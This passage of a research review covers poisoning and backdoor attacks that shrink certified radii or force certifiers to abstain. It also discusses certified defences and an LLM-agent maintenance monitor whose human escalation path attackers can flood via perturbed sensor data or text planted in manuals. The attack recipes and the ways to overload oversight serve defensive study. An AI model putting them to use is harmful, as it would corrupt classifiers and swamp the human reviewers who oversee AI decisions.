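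Weight regularisation, a known defence against poisoning that penalises large network weights, helps little here. On the digit 8 at σ = 0.5, poisoning cut the ACR from 1.48 to 0.73. With the strongest regularisation tested, poisoning cut the ACR only from 0.85 to 0.72, but the regularisation itself had lowered the clean ACR by nearly as much as the attack did without it.

### Smaller radii, wrong answers and abstentions

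The average certified radius (ACR) counts wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so it can fall because these become more common or because the other radii shrink. Dividing the ACR by the share of images that are correctly classified and certified gives the mean radius of those images. Poisoning reduces this mean from about 0.61 to 0.22 for ships under Gaussian augmentation. For the digit 8 at σ = 0.5, 90.7% of images are still correctly classified and certified after poisoning, down from 99.2%, but their mean radius drops from about 1.49 to 0.81.

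Mehra and colleagues do not separate the zeros into errors and abstentions in either the paper or its supplement. For ships under Gaussian augmentation, the zeros rise from 14% to 73%, and abstentions could be a small or large share of them. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY abstains only if the leading class has less than about 50.5% of the votes. If nearly all votes went to two classes, few images would fall between 50% and 50.5%, and most of the 73% would be errors. Abstentions could be common if the votes for a poisoned ship were spread over several classes, because none might reach a majority.

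If a system requires a radius of 0.25, each image that it classifies correctly and certifies at that radius adds at least 0.25 to the sum behind the ACR. The ACR of 0.059 after poisoning therefore allows at most 24% such images. On clean data the share was at least 43%, because no radius can exceed 0.95 at these settings and a smaller share could not produce an ACR of 0.521. So poisoning prevents this system from giving the right answer on at least about 20% of all ships. Some of those ships may get a certified wrong answer, such as "airplane", instead of a rejection.

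An attacker targeting availability could optimise for abstention directly. The attack works with any differentiable measure of robustness, so its upper level could minimise the radius of the leading class, whether or not that class is correct. The published version's objective does not reward pushing an image further once it is misclassified, so many of the misclassified ships may lie close to the boundary, where PREDICT with 100 copies would often abstain.

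Poisoning also makes inputs easier to attack. Mehra and colleagues ran a gradient attack on the smoothed classifier using 100 test images of ships. With poisoning, the average perturbation needed to change the classifier's answer fell from 1.75 to 0.13, although images that the poisoned classifier already misclassifies may account for part of the drop.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must control every training image of a class and be able to simulate the victim's training. The first requirement is demanding, but it is conceivable if one contributor supplies the class or the operator scrapes it from a few websites. The evidence comes from two datasets of small images, because Mehra and colleagues left ImageNet for future work, where solving the two-level problem takes too much computation.

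An attack on a single input needs less access. In one experiment, researchers targeted five test images of birds. For each, they poisoned the 500 training images of birds closest to it, 1% of the data, with pixel changes of up to 0.06. The average certified radius of the five images fell from 0.63 to 0.26. An attacker could use this against one face or vehicle, and the average certified radius over a test set would not reveal it.

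Even the attack on a whole class can be hard to see in the overall ACR. If the ACR of one class in ten falls from 0.521 to 0.059 and the others stay the same, the overall ACR drops by less than 0.05. An operator is much more likely to notice the attack by reporting radii for each class on test images from a separate, trusted source.

The attack has had little direct follow-up. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists it among related work but studies how well smoothed classifiers generalise. A related result comes from federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model and some may be malicious. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) attacked CRFL, a defence that certifies predictions against small patterns added to the input. Under attack, CRFL could not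 certify any test input against a pattern with an ℓ2 norm above 0.0035.

### Defences that certify the label

Certified defences against poisoning guarantee that the predicted label for a given test input would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to a certain number of training examples. They do not guarantee that the certified radius around that input would stay the same. Several papers also call the number of training examples a "certified radius", although it does not measure the size of a change to the input.

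Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k separate parts and train one base classifier on each. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into, so adding or removing an example affects only one classifier. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes. Since one changed vote narrows the lead by at most two, the label is safe against a number of additions and removals equal to half the lead, rounded down. If 151 of 250 classifiers vote "ship" and 60 vote "airplane", the lead is 91 and the label survives any 45 changes. (A tie-breaking rule can lower the number by one when the lead is even.)

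Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine changes, which covers four altered images. The attack on ships altered about 4,500. On MNIST, they could certify at least half against over 500 changes, or some 250 altered images, but the attack on the digit 8 altered more than 5,000. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raised the share of certified test images by up to three or four percentage points, which is not enough to cover attacks of this size.

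A poisoner can also attack these certificates. Suppose the operator releases an answer only if it is certified against 30 training changes. In the earlier example, where the certificate covers 45 changes, an attacker who makes 16 changes may reduce it to 29, and the system then rejects the input even though its label has not changed. To guarantee an answer after m changes, the operator needs a certificate for 30 + m changes on the clean data, just as perturbed inputs require R(x) ≥ r + ε.

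Other defences cover changes to labels only. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, apply smoothing to the training labels. In effect, they flip each label at random with probability q, retrain many times and take a vote, but for linear classifiers on fixed features they can bound the result without sampling. With two classes and a vote share p for the leader, the prediction survives r flipped labels if

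r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers 19 label flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the defence also covers attacks that leave labels intact, because changing an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label. This is doubtful for the poisoned ships, which still look like ships. The certificate also assumes fixed features, but altering an image changes its features, which changes the weight of every training label in the prediction.

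Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, tighten the guarantees against label flips. The partition method assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a base classifier's vote. They instead calculate how many flips each classifier needs and find the fewest total flips that would change the ensemble's answer. With this approach, an ensemble of 10 classifiers on CIFAR-10 tolerated 219 flips for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173 for 1,000 classifiers.

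For a single network with two classes, the calculation can be simple. With strong regularisation, every training example has the same weight, and the prediction is the sign of a sum in which each term is an example's label times its similarity to the test input. If the terms are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the sum is 7. Flipping the label behind the 3 reduces the sum to 1, and flipping one of the 2s as well makes it −3. No single flip changes the prediction, but some pairs do. The result is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones. Mehra and colleagues' attack flips no labels, so even an exact certificate of this kind does not apply to it.

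### Certificates for altered images with intact labels

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, come closest to studying this threat. They consider an attacker who changes a limited number of training images by a limited amount each, with or without changing labels, and their framework can also cover changes to the test input. They train thousands of classifiers on small random samples of the training set, called bags, with noise added to the images. The defence relies on most bags containing few poisoned images. With 100 images per bag, 90% of bags are free of poison if the attacker alters 0.1% of the training set, but only about one in 38,000 is if the attacker alters 10%.

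Limiting the size of each change helps certification only when the limit is tight. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea could certify against many more poisoned images when each change was limited to an ℓ2 size of 1, but a limit of 2 was hardly better than none. The pixel limit of 0.1 that Mehra and colleagues used on MNIST allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 2.8.

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) also deals with altered images whose labels are intact, but its attacker wants a chosen test image to be mislabeled. A guarantee against that does not stop the radius from shrinking. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) explains that such a certificate shows that an attacker's changes to the training data could not have altered the answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In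 the one-dimensional example, the clean input at −1 keeps its label while its radius falls. With a required radius of 0.95, the system would answer before the poisoning and reject the input afterwards, although a certificate for the label would be correct throughout.

### Protecting the certification rate

To guarantee availability, a defence would have to show that the system still issues a test-time certificate after poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) offers one possible route by bounding all the parameters that training could reach under a limited attack. An operator could in principle look for the smallest certified radius within those bounds. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, however, the bounds become too loose to be useful within a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes.

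The partition method could be adapted more directly. Its proof works for any deterministic base classifier, so each of the k classifiers could run a deterministic certifier on the input with a required radius r. Let n_c be the number that certify class c. No perturbation up to r can change those votes, so if n_c is more than half of k, the ensemble returns c everywhere within r. Each addition or removal in the training set can cost at most one of the certified votes. The ensemble therefore keeps its certificate after any m changes if

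n_c − m > k/2

With 250 classifiers, of which 160 certify "ship", the certificate would survive any 34 changes, or 17 altered images. The share of test inputs that meet this condition would be a guaranteed lower bound on the certification rate after poisoning. On CIFAR-10, though, each classifier would have only about 200 training images, so probably few inputs would get 160 certified votes. Fewer, better-trained classifiers would help, but the ensemble would tolerate fewer changes.

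## Backdoor triggers that make certification fail

If poisoned training data shrinks radii on ordinary inputs, an operator can find out by certifying a trusted test set. A backdoor avoids that check by using a trigger, a pattern that changes a poisoned model's behaviour when the attacker adds it to an input. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2023) trained networks that did about as well as clean ones on ordinary images, in both accuracy and certification. But when the trigger, a small white square, appeared in the corner of an image, the certifier usually failed.

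The attacker wants triggered inputs to make the system abstain and call its fallback, whereas most earlier backdoors make a network give a wrong label. To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker has to preserve the network's accuracy and certification rate on clean images, because an operator who relies on certificates will measure both.

A clean image's certificate doesn't protect against the trigger, because the trigger changes pixels by more than the certificate allows. Lorenz and colleagues certify against changes of at most ε to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and their largest ε is 0.05. The trigger turns a 4 × 4 patch of pixels white, which can change each pixel by as much as 1.0. The clean image's certificate remains valid, but the triggered image lies far outside the region it covers and needs its own certificate.

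### Training a network against its certifier

In the direct attack, the attacker controls the training, as a supplier who delivers a finished network would. The attacker adds a loss that closes the gap a certificate requires between the predicted class's lower bound and the other classes' upper bounds. For a triggered image whose right class is y, write l_y for the lower bound on that class's score and u_i for the upper bound on the score of class i. The loss is

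L_backdoor = max(0, min over i ≠ y of (l_y − u_i))

Suppose that on a stop sign with the trigger, "stop" scores at least 3.0, "yield" at most 2.3 and "no entry" at most 1.0. The gaps are 0.7 and 2.0, and the loss is the smaller gap, 0.7. Training reduces the loss until the score ranges for "yield" and "stop" meet. One overlapping class is enough to prevent a certificate for "stop", so the loss stays at zero once the ranges overlap. If the loss could go below zero, training could keep lowering it by widening the overlap, and would diverge.

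The attacker trains the network on a weighted sum of three losses:

αL_accuracy + βL_robust + γL_backdoor

L_accuracy is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. L_robust widens the gap between the bounds on clean images, using CROWN-IBP, an existing provable training method. The network therefore learns wide gaps on images without the square and overlapping ranges on images with it. Because L_backdoor reaches zero quickly, the attacker can give it a large weight without harming the other two aims.

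L_backdoor prevents certificates only for the right class. If the network confidently labels a triggered stop sign "yield", this loss is zero and the certifier may certify "yield". The attacker can prevent this by adding a fourth loss that trains the network to predict the right label on triggered images. The right class then has the highest score but can't be certified.

Results on MNIST's handwritten digits fit this explanation. At ε = 0.05, the direct attack without the fourth loss lowered the certification rate on triggered digits from 94.8% to 20.5%. With the fourth loss, the rate fell to 0.0%, the largest drop in the experiments, and the network still labelled 98.6% of triggered digits correctly. At ε = 0.01, the fourth loss made the attack much weaker, and 95.7% of triggered digits were still certified. Such a small change can't easily alter the prediction of a network that is confident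 about an image.

Triggered images can fail certification because they lie close to a decision boundary or because the network has learned to make the certifier's bounds loose, and the certification rate does not distinguish between these causes. If the fallback is a slower, more precise certifier, its tighter bounds could recover certificates lost to loose bounds, but not those lost because the images are close to a boundary.

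### Random labels on 1% of the data

In the indirect attack, the attacker only needs to add training examples. The attacker takes clean images, puts the white square on them and gives each a label drawn at random from all the classes. In the main experiments, the number of added images equaled 1% of the clean training set. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, that is 600 added images, about 540 of which would have a wrong label.

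The usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. If all K labels are equally likely, the average loss on a triggered image is

−(1/K)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K)

The training loss on triggered images is smallest when the network gives every class probability 1/K, or 10% for each of the ten digits. Equal probabilities mean equal scores, so the certifier finds no gap between the classes. If the attacker had labelled every triggered image "3", the network would have learned to answer "3" confidently, and the certifier could have certified that answer. The rest of the training set contains no white squares, so the network learns to classify clean images as usual.

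The random-label attacker doesn't need to know the network, the training method or the certifier. The attack also needs far fewer images than Mehra and colleagues' attack on certified radii, which had to simulate the victim's training and alter a tenth of the data. But their attack left every label correct. The random-label attack is easier to see, because a person checking labels would find hundreds of mislabelled digits, all with the same white square.

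### Results on handwritten digits

Lorenz and colleagues tested a network of four fully connected layers with three kinds of training. Ordinary training does nothing to improve robustness, adversarial training adds attacked images, and provable training optimises the certifier's bounds. The table gives the certification rate on triggered digits for a clean network and then an attacked one. The rates include certified predictions whether or not the label is right.

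| Attack and training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (three losses) | 98.2% → 61.5% | 97.2% → 14.6% | 96.5% → 17.0% | 95.7% → 10.5% | 94.8% → 20.5% |
| 1% poison, ordinary | 96.9% → 53.6% | 88.3% → 15.6% | 58.3% → 1.4% | 20.6% → 0.0% | 4.0% → 0.0% |
| 1% poison, adversarial | 97.7% → 49.9% | 92.3% → 15.7% | 70.6% → 2.6% | 33.8% → 0.0% | 10.3% → 0.0% |
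| 1% poison, provable | 98.2% → 49.2% | 97.2% → 33.8% | 96.5% → 45.9% | 95.7% → 84.7% | 94.8% → 93.6% |

The white square has little effect on a clean network, so the drops come from the attack on training. On clean digits, the direct attack changed the certification rate by at most 0.4 points, the 1% poison changed it by at most 6, and accuracy barely changed. An operator testing with clean images would therefore have little reason to suspect an attack.

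In their abstract, Lorenz and colleagues say that poisoning 1% of the data can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs that carry the trigger. Four cells in the table match this figure, but the clean networks in those cells certified only 4% to 34% of triggered digits, so most of the abstentions would have occurred without an attack. The table's largest drop at 1% poison is 77 points, with adversarial training at ε = 0.02. In that case, at least 83% of the digits that a clean network could certify lost their certificates.

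Even less poison can be enough. In a separate experiment with ordinary training at ε = 0.02, adding 0.5% triggered images lowered the certification rate from 88.3% to 8.9%. Adding 1% lowered it to 3.5%, and larger amounts made little further difference. The table gives 15.6% for the same training method, ε and amount of poison. The attack removes most certificates on either figure. Separate training runs may explain the difference, in which case any single figure in the table could be off by ten points or more.

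### Certified wrong answers

The 1% attack hardly reduced certification when the victim used provable training with a large ε. At ε = 0.05, the network still certified 93.6% of triggered digits. An operator would choose provable training at this ε, because a clean network with ordinary training certified only about 4% of images. So the attack fails to force abstention in a setting where online certification would work well.

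The system is still unsafe. With provable training and 1% poison, accuracy on triggered digits was 8.8%, no better than guessing. This is apparently an average over the networks trained for the five values of ε. If the network for ε = 0.05 was about as accurate as the average, it gave certified wrong answers on roughly 85% of triggered digits. Even if the other four networks got every triggered digit wrong, its accuracy could be at most 44%, and about half of its answers would still be certified and wrong.

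Lorenz and colleagues suspect that provable training puts so much weight on robust predictions that the network learns to predict arbitrary labels robustly. This is plausible because a certificate only requires the top class's lead over the others to be larger than the change a permitted perturbation could cause, so even a tiny lead can be enough. Suppose the network gives every triggered digit a score of 1.02 for "3" and 1.00 for every other class. If perturbations can move each score by 0.3, the ranges overlap and the certifier issues no certificate. If they can move each score by only 0.005, "3" is certified. Provable training at a large ε makes the network very insensitive to small changes, so random labels may leave it with nearly equal scores for all classes and still certifiable.

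In that case, an attack meant to harm availability harms integrity instead, and the operator gets no warning from the abstention rate. Lorenz and colleagues treat accuracy on triggered images as unimportant because the operator doesn't know the trigger and can't test for it. That is a good reason to ignore this accuracy when asking whether the operator would detect the backdoor, but not when asking what harm the backdoor does in use.

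### Traffic signs, deeper networks and another certifier

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the indirect attack on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, using a network with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They used smaller values of ε than for digits because the task is harder. The table compares clean and poisoned networks on both kinds of image.

| Training | ε | Clean images | Triggered images |
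|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 46.7% → 38.4% | 47.3% → 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 18.7% → 11.0% | 19.3% → 3.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.005 | 62.5% → 56.4% | 63.1% → 17.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.010 | 40.1% → 32.0% | 40.5% → 9.3% |
| Provable | 0.005 | 83.2% → 82.2% | 83.0% → 40.8% |
| Provable | 0.010 | 73.4% → 73.5% | 73.4% → 32.2% |

The attack is less well hidden on signs than on digits. With ordinary training at ε = 0.010, the poison removed two fifths of the certificates on clean signs, more than the "slight" drop Lorenz and colleagues describe. To notice this, an operator would need a comparable network trained on clean data, which few will have. With provable training, the poison left certification on clean signs almost unchanged but still removed more than half of the certificates on triggered signs.

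Lorenz and colleagues tried smaller values of ε on the deeper network, which has six convolutional layers, because the certifier could certify nothing for it at ε = 0.01. The trigger lowered the certification rate from 20% to 10% at ε = 0.005 and from 50% to 32% at ε = 0.003. They conclude that the size of the network does not limit the attack, because the attacker prepares the poison without touching the network. Network size does not affect the attacker's effort, but the measured effect was weaker on the deeper network. At ε = 0.005 the trigger removed half of its certificates, compared with more than two thirds for the smaller network with the same kind of training.

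They also checked the poisoned digit networks at ε = 0.02 with a second certifier, DeepPoly. It certified 15.9%, 15.8% and 33.8% of triggered digits for networks with ordinary, adversarial and provable training, compared with 15.6%, 15.7% and 33.8% for the first certifier. The two certifiers gave identical rates on clean digits. The attack evidently doesn't depend on a quirk of one program, but the close agreement suggests that the two certifiers compute nearly the same bounds, so the test gives little evidence about certifiers that work differently.

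### Road signs, app stores and the load on the fallback

Two hypothetical scenarios show how an attacker could use such a backdoor. In one, a car maker buys its sign-recognition network from a supplier, and an attacker in the supply chain plants the backdoor by the direct method. When an inconspicuous sticker, the trigger, is on a sign, the network fails to certify its reading and the car prompts the driver to take over. In the other, an app store scans every new app and update for malware and sends uncertified results to human reviewers. The attacker poisons a public malware dataset that the store uses to train its scanner, then puts a harmless-looking piece of code into apps as the trigger.

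The experiments used a digital square that always covered the same pixels, and did not include stickers on real signs or any malware. A sticker seen from a moving car changes in size, angle and brightness, so the attacker would have to train the backdoor to respond to the sticker despite those changes.

To estimate the damage, Lorenz and colleagues use two averages. If the fallback is a weaker model that always answers, the system's utility, for example its accuracy, is

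u_total = (1 − a)u_model + a·u_fallback

where a is the abstention rate. Suppose the model is right on 98% of the inputs it answers and a simple set of rules is right on 80%. The adversarially trained digit network at ε = 0.02, after poisoning, abstained on 8.5% of clean digits and 84.3% of triggered ones. With these rates, the system would be right 96.5% of the time on clean inputs and 82.8% on triggered ones.

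The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate whenever it answers. That assumption fails badly with provable training at ε = 0.05. The model abstained on only 6.4% of triggered digits, so the formula gives a utility of about 97%. If accuracy was near the 8.8% average, the true utility would be at most about 14%.

When a fallback takes time or money, the measure is again the average time or money spent per input, c_model + a·c_fallback. This average can look tolerable while the review queue grows without limit, because reviewers have a fixed capacity.

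Suppose an app store receives 10,000 submissions a day and employs 25 reviewers, who each check six apps an hour for eight hours, or 1,200 a day in total. If the scanner had the digit network's abstention rates, ordinary submissions would require 850 reviews a day, leaving capacity for 350 more. The attacker could use up that capacity with 416 triggered submissions a day.

With 2,000 triggered submissions, the store needs 2,536 reviews a day, more than twice what the team can do. Although the overall abstention rate is only 21%, the backlog grows by 1,336 apps a day. After five days, a new app that needs review waits more than five days.

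Limiting submissions per account would slow this attacker down. But Lorenz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead put the trigger into a widely used programming library, where the limit would not help. If 2,000 of the usual 10,000 apps contained the library, the store would need 2,366 reviews a day, and the triggered apps would all come from honest developers. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because tests on clean data show only the occasional hard case.

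Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and allows providers to achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but it sets no minimum capacity for a backup plan. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Poisoning that forces a classifier to abstain counts as data poisoning, but it is less clear whether an abstention counts as a "mistake".

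### Defences designed for wrong labels

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defences on their poisoned networks. Fine-pruning had some effect. It assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The defender therefore removes the least active neurons, then trains the network a little more on trusted data. The table gives results for the digit network with ordinary training at ε = 0.02. The pruned layer had 128 neurons.

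| Neurons removed | Clean: accuracy | Clean: certified | Triggered: accuracy | Triggered: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 86.6% | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| 25% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 36.3% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 89.0% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| 75% | 97.8% | 90.8% | 63.6% | 38.0% |

Removing three quarters of the neurons more than doubled the certification rate on triggered digits, but 62% of them still got no certificate. At 25%, the certification rate rose to 36.3% while accuracy fell to 25.2%, so at least 11% of triggered digits must have received a certified wrong answer. A defender who looked only at the certification rate would count these as recovered.

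Neural Cleanse, another of the defences, failed to detect the backdoor. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to every clean image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor leading to it. Random labels don't tie the trigger to any one label, so no label stood out. The later steps of the defence start from the pattern found in this search, so they could not remove the backdoor either.

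Trojan network detection also failed. It reconstructs an input that strongly activates the network's neurons and measures how much the class scores change compared with a clean input. An unusually large change indicates a backdoor. In the poisoned network, all the scores changed by similar amounts.

Both detectors fail because they look for a preferred wrong label. A defender could adapt Neural Cleanse to search for a small pattern that removes certificates from many clean images. This might raise false alarms, since an unpoisoned network may also be sensitive to some patterns. During operation, reviewers could check the rejected inputs for a shared pattern, because a trigger has to recur. Neither check would restore the lost certificates, but the operator could use either one to decide whether to retrain.

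### Whether the attack extends to randomized smoothing

All the tested certifiers compute bounds on a network's scores. Lorenz and colleagues conjecture that attackers could probably plant similar backdoors in other certifiers, such as randomized smoothing.

The noise used in smoothing would probably not hide the trigger. Turning 16 pixels from black to white changes the image by 4 in ℓ2 norm, or eight standard deviations at σ = 0.5, so a network could easily learn to recognise the square through the noise. The trigger is also too large for a certificate to cover, because CERTIFY can report a radius of at most about 1.9 at that noise level.

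The effect of random labels on the votes is harder to predict. Suppose a poisoned base classifier gives a triggered digit a probability of 11% for "3" and just under 10% for each other digit. If the noise changes which digit comes out on top, the votes scatter, no class gets a majority and CERTIFY abstains. But if "3" stays slightly ahead on every noisy copy, it gets all the votes and the largest radius that CERTIFY can report. Low confidence alone would therefore not force abstention, because each vote counts only the top class and ignores its margin, and CERTIFY could again certify a wrong answer.

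An attacker who controls the training has a more dependable method, based on the "soft" radius that Mehra and colleagues used for poisoning. This radius replaces votes with average probabilities, which training can adjust gradually. The attacker could keep it large on clean images and shrink it on triggered ones, much as the direct attack does with a certifier's bounds.

Some backdoor defences use smoothing, adding noise to training and test examples to counteract the trigger. *Cert-SSB* (2025) points out that such defences implicitly treat all examples as equally far from the decision boundary. To certify more predictions against backdoors, it chooses a separate amount of noise for each example. This could reduce abstention on ordinary inputs, but like the certified defences against poisoning, it protects the label and not the certification rate.

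### Certifying training and inference together

Lorenz and colleagues end their paper by calling for provable guarantees against attacks on training, to be combined with certificates for inputs at inference. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) later presented *FullCert*, which they describe as the first certifier with sound, deterministic bounds for both training and inference.

Such a certificate has to cover changes to both the weights and the input, as a one-weight model shows. Suppose "stop" leads "yield" by w·x, where w is a trained weight and x is an input that an attacker can move between 0.9 and 1.1. With w = 2.0, the lead is at least 1.8. If poisoned data could have moved w anywhere between 1.2 and 2.8, the lead is still at least 1.08, and "stop" is safe against both attacks together. If the range for w is instead −0.2 to 4.2, the lead could be negative, and the certifier has to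 withhold its certificate.

A joint certificate is harder to get than an ordinary one, so a system that requires it will abstain more often. On an input with the white square, the poisoned network may answer "3" where a network trained on clean data would answer "8". A sound certifier that allows for up to 1% of the training data being poisoned has to consider both networks, so it can't certify either answer. This would prevent the certified wrong answers seen with provable training, but the attacker would still cause an abstention.

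Availability is protected only if every network that the attacker's poison could produce still certifies inputs with the trigger. At most values of ε, the random-label attack proves that the training methods tested don't meet this condition. No certifier, however precise, could prove that they do, so the training would have to change.

Tighter bounds would at least reduce the abstentions caused by the certifier's own imprecision. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) computes its bounds with mixed-integer bilinear programming, a form of optimisation that can handle products of two unknown quantities. This suits training on uncertain data, where both the weights and the inputs they multiply are uncertain. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* also covers backdoor attacks, including unlimited changes to inputs and labels, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues'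 objection that its bounds soon become too loose applies here as well.

*PECAN* (2023) trains separate networks on separate parts of the data, like the partition method of Levine and Feizi, so it does not need to trace the poison through training. Each network abstains unless its prediction is provably unchanged by a trigger, and the system combines the remaining votes. On real backdoor attacks, *PECAN* reports an attack success rate an order of magnitude lower than that of several baselines. An attack in such tests normally succeeds by causing a wrong label, so this rate does not measure how often the trigger would send inputs to the fallback.

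In an ensemble of this kind, enough abstentions by individual networks can make the whole ensemble abstain. Suppose 35 of 50 networks certify "stop", 5 certify "yield" and 10 abstain. In the worst case, all ten would have voted "yield" without the trigger, so the secure lead is 35 − 5 − 10 = 20. Each poisoned part can reduce this lead by two, so "stop" is safe if the attacker has reached no more than nine parts. The 600 poisoned images of the digit experiment, spread at random, would reach all 50. The attacker can reduce the lead just by making networks abstain. A network that abstains instead of certifying "stop" takes one vote from the leader and adds one to the possible opposition, which reduces the lead as much as a vote for the wrong class would.

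## Forced escalation in language-model systems

An attacker can also overload the fallback of a system built around a large language model (LLM) by altering the sensor readings or documents the model uses. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for LLM agents that schedule machine maintenance. A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of a machine's sensor data and predicts how many cycles remain before the machine fails. The agent uses this prediction and retrieved manual pages to issue work orders. ConfGuard checks the prediction first and escalates the decision to a human planner if the prediction breaks a physical rule.

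ConfGuard guarantees a calibrated bound on false abstention, which limits how often the monitor escalates on average when nobody is attacking. This bound does not certify a classifier's robustness or show that any prediction or decision would stay the same under a perturbation.

### A rule based on wear

A machine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard takes the last k predictions it accepted for a machine, subtracts each one's age in cycles, and uses the median as its reference. Suppose the last five predictions were 84, 83, 82, 81 and 80. After subtraction, each gives 79, so the reference is 79. A new prediction of 50 is 29 cycles below the reference. With k = 5, the monitor allows a gap of 18.2 cycles, so it escalates the decision to a planner. It also escalates if a prediction is too far above the reference, or if the prediction's margin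 of error reaches too far below zero.

Rejected predictions do not enter the history, so an attack that the monitor detects cannot shift the reference. But if the network's predictions have changed for a reason other than an attack, the outdated reference can cause a series of further rejections.

### Calibration on whole trajectories

Such runs make the threshold hard to calibrate. The simplest method treats each 30-cycle window of clean data as a separate example and sets the threshold so that 5% of windows exceed it. But consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, and one rejection affects the next. With k = 5, a monitor calibrated this way escalated 14.0% of clean test windows.

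Arunkumar and colleagues instead calibrate on whole trajectories, each of which is the record of one machine. They run the monitor on m clean trajectories with its thresholds multiplied by λ. L_i(λ) is the share of windows in trajectory i that it escalates. For a target rate ρ, they choose the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_m(λ) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ

Raising the threshold can occasionally cause more escalations, because it changes which predictions enter the history. For each L_i, the method therefore uses the highest share of escalated windows found at λ or any larger threshold. The added 1 stands for the next machine and assumes the worst case, in which the monitor escalates all its windows. With 50 trajectories and ρ = 5%, the average share across the calibration machines can be at most 3.1%. With fewer than 19 trajectories, the added 1 alone exceeds the limit, so the method sets an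 infinite threshold.

The bound holds if the next machine's trajectory is exchangeable with the others, meaning that all orderings of the m + 1 trajectories are equally likely. An attacked trajectory breaks this condition because the attacker has altered it but not the calibration data. The bound then no longer limits how often the monitor escalates. Even without an attack, it limits only the average escalation rate over machines.

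### From 2.7% to 96.1% escalation

The main tests use FD001, a public dataset of simulated jet engines, with 100 test engines and 10,196 windows. With a history length of k = 30, the monitor escalated 2.7% of clean windows, against a target of 5%. Arunkumar and colleagues then fitted a perturbation to break the physical rule on the same engines. The perturbation forced escalation on 96.1% of queries, and on 98.8% with k = 5.

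The attacker may change each sensor value by at most ε, but the paper gives no number for ε, so it is hard to judge how much access or effort the attack requires. On the median test window, an optimised attack could lower the prediction by 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. In the example above, a drop of 19 cycles, from 79 to 60, would trigger escalation, so the median reduction is about three and a half times what is needed.

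Arunkumar and colleagues price each escalation at $45 of a planner's time. The attack costs $43 per decision, calculated as for other fallbacks. In clean runs with an LLM, the monitor escalated 8% of decisions, at an average cost of $3.60 per decision. It escalated this often because the runs used only windows from after wear had set in, when predictions are noisier.

A second check compares the agent's decision with the one a fixed rule derives from the prediction. If they differ, the LLM gets one retry before the system escalates. The retry protects availability when an attacker plants text in the manuals to change the decision. Under that attack, the system completed 92% of its tasks with the retry and 45% without it. A retry would not help against the sensor attack, because the network would read the same altered data.

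### Monitoring the escalation rate

Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend against forced escalation, but they argue that it is conspicuous. A corrupted decision is dangerous because it can go unnoticed, and an attacker who forces escalation gives up that secrecy. The operator also knows the normal escalation rate from calibration, so a much higher rate across the fleet is evidence of an attack. The researchers have not tested an alarm based on this idea.

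Nobody would overlook the measured attack, which raised the escalation rate from 2.7% to 96%. An attacker who targeted only two engines out of 100 could stay hidden, because the fleet-wide rate would rise only to about 4.6%, below the 5% target. An operator could monitor each engine separately, but rates vary even without an attack, and for about one engine in ten the monitor escalated at least 7.6% of windows. The fleet-wide rate can also rise without an attack. In one simulated fleet, the average reached 6.1% because operating conditions differed from those in the calibration data.

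An alarm alerts the operator to the attack but does not restore service. Until someone removes the attacker's access, nearly every decision still goes to the planners. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting the number of escalations per machine. This would protect the planners from overload, but nobody would review the decisions above the limit. If the agent acted on those decisions unchecked, the attacker could corrupt them. Without a monitor, a single fixed perturbation caused false maintenance alarms on 70.2% of healthy windows. If nobody acted on them, a failing engine might go unrepaired. To keep working during an attack, the operator needs information that the attacker cannot alter, such as a second set of sensors or a manual inspection.

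### Blocker documents

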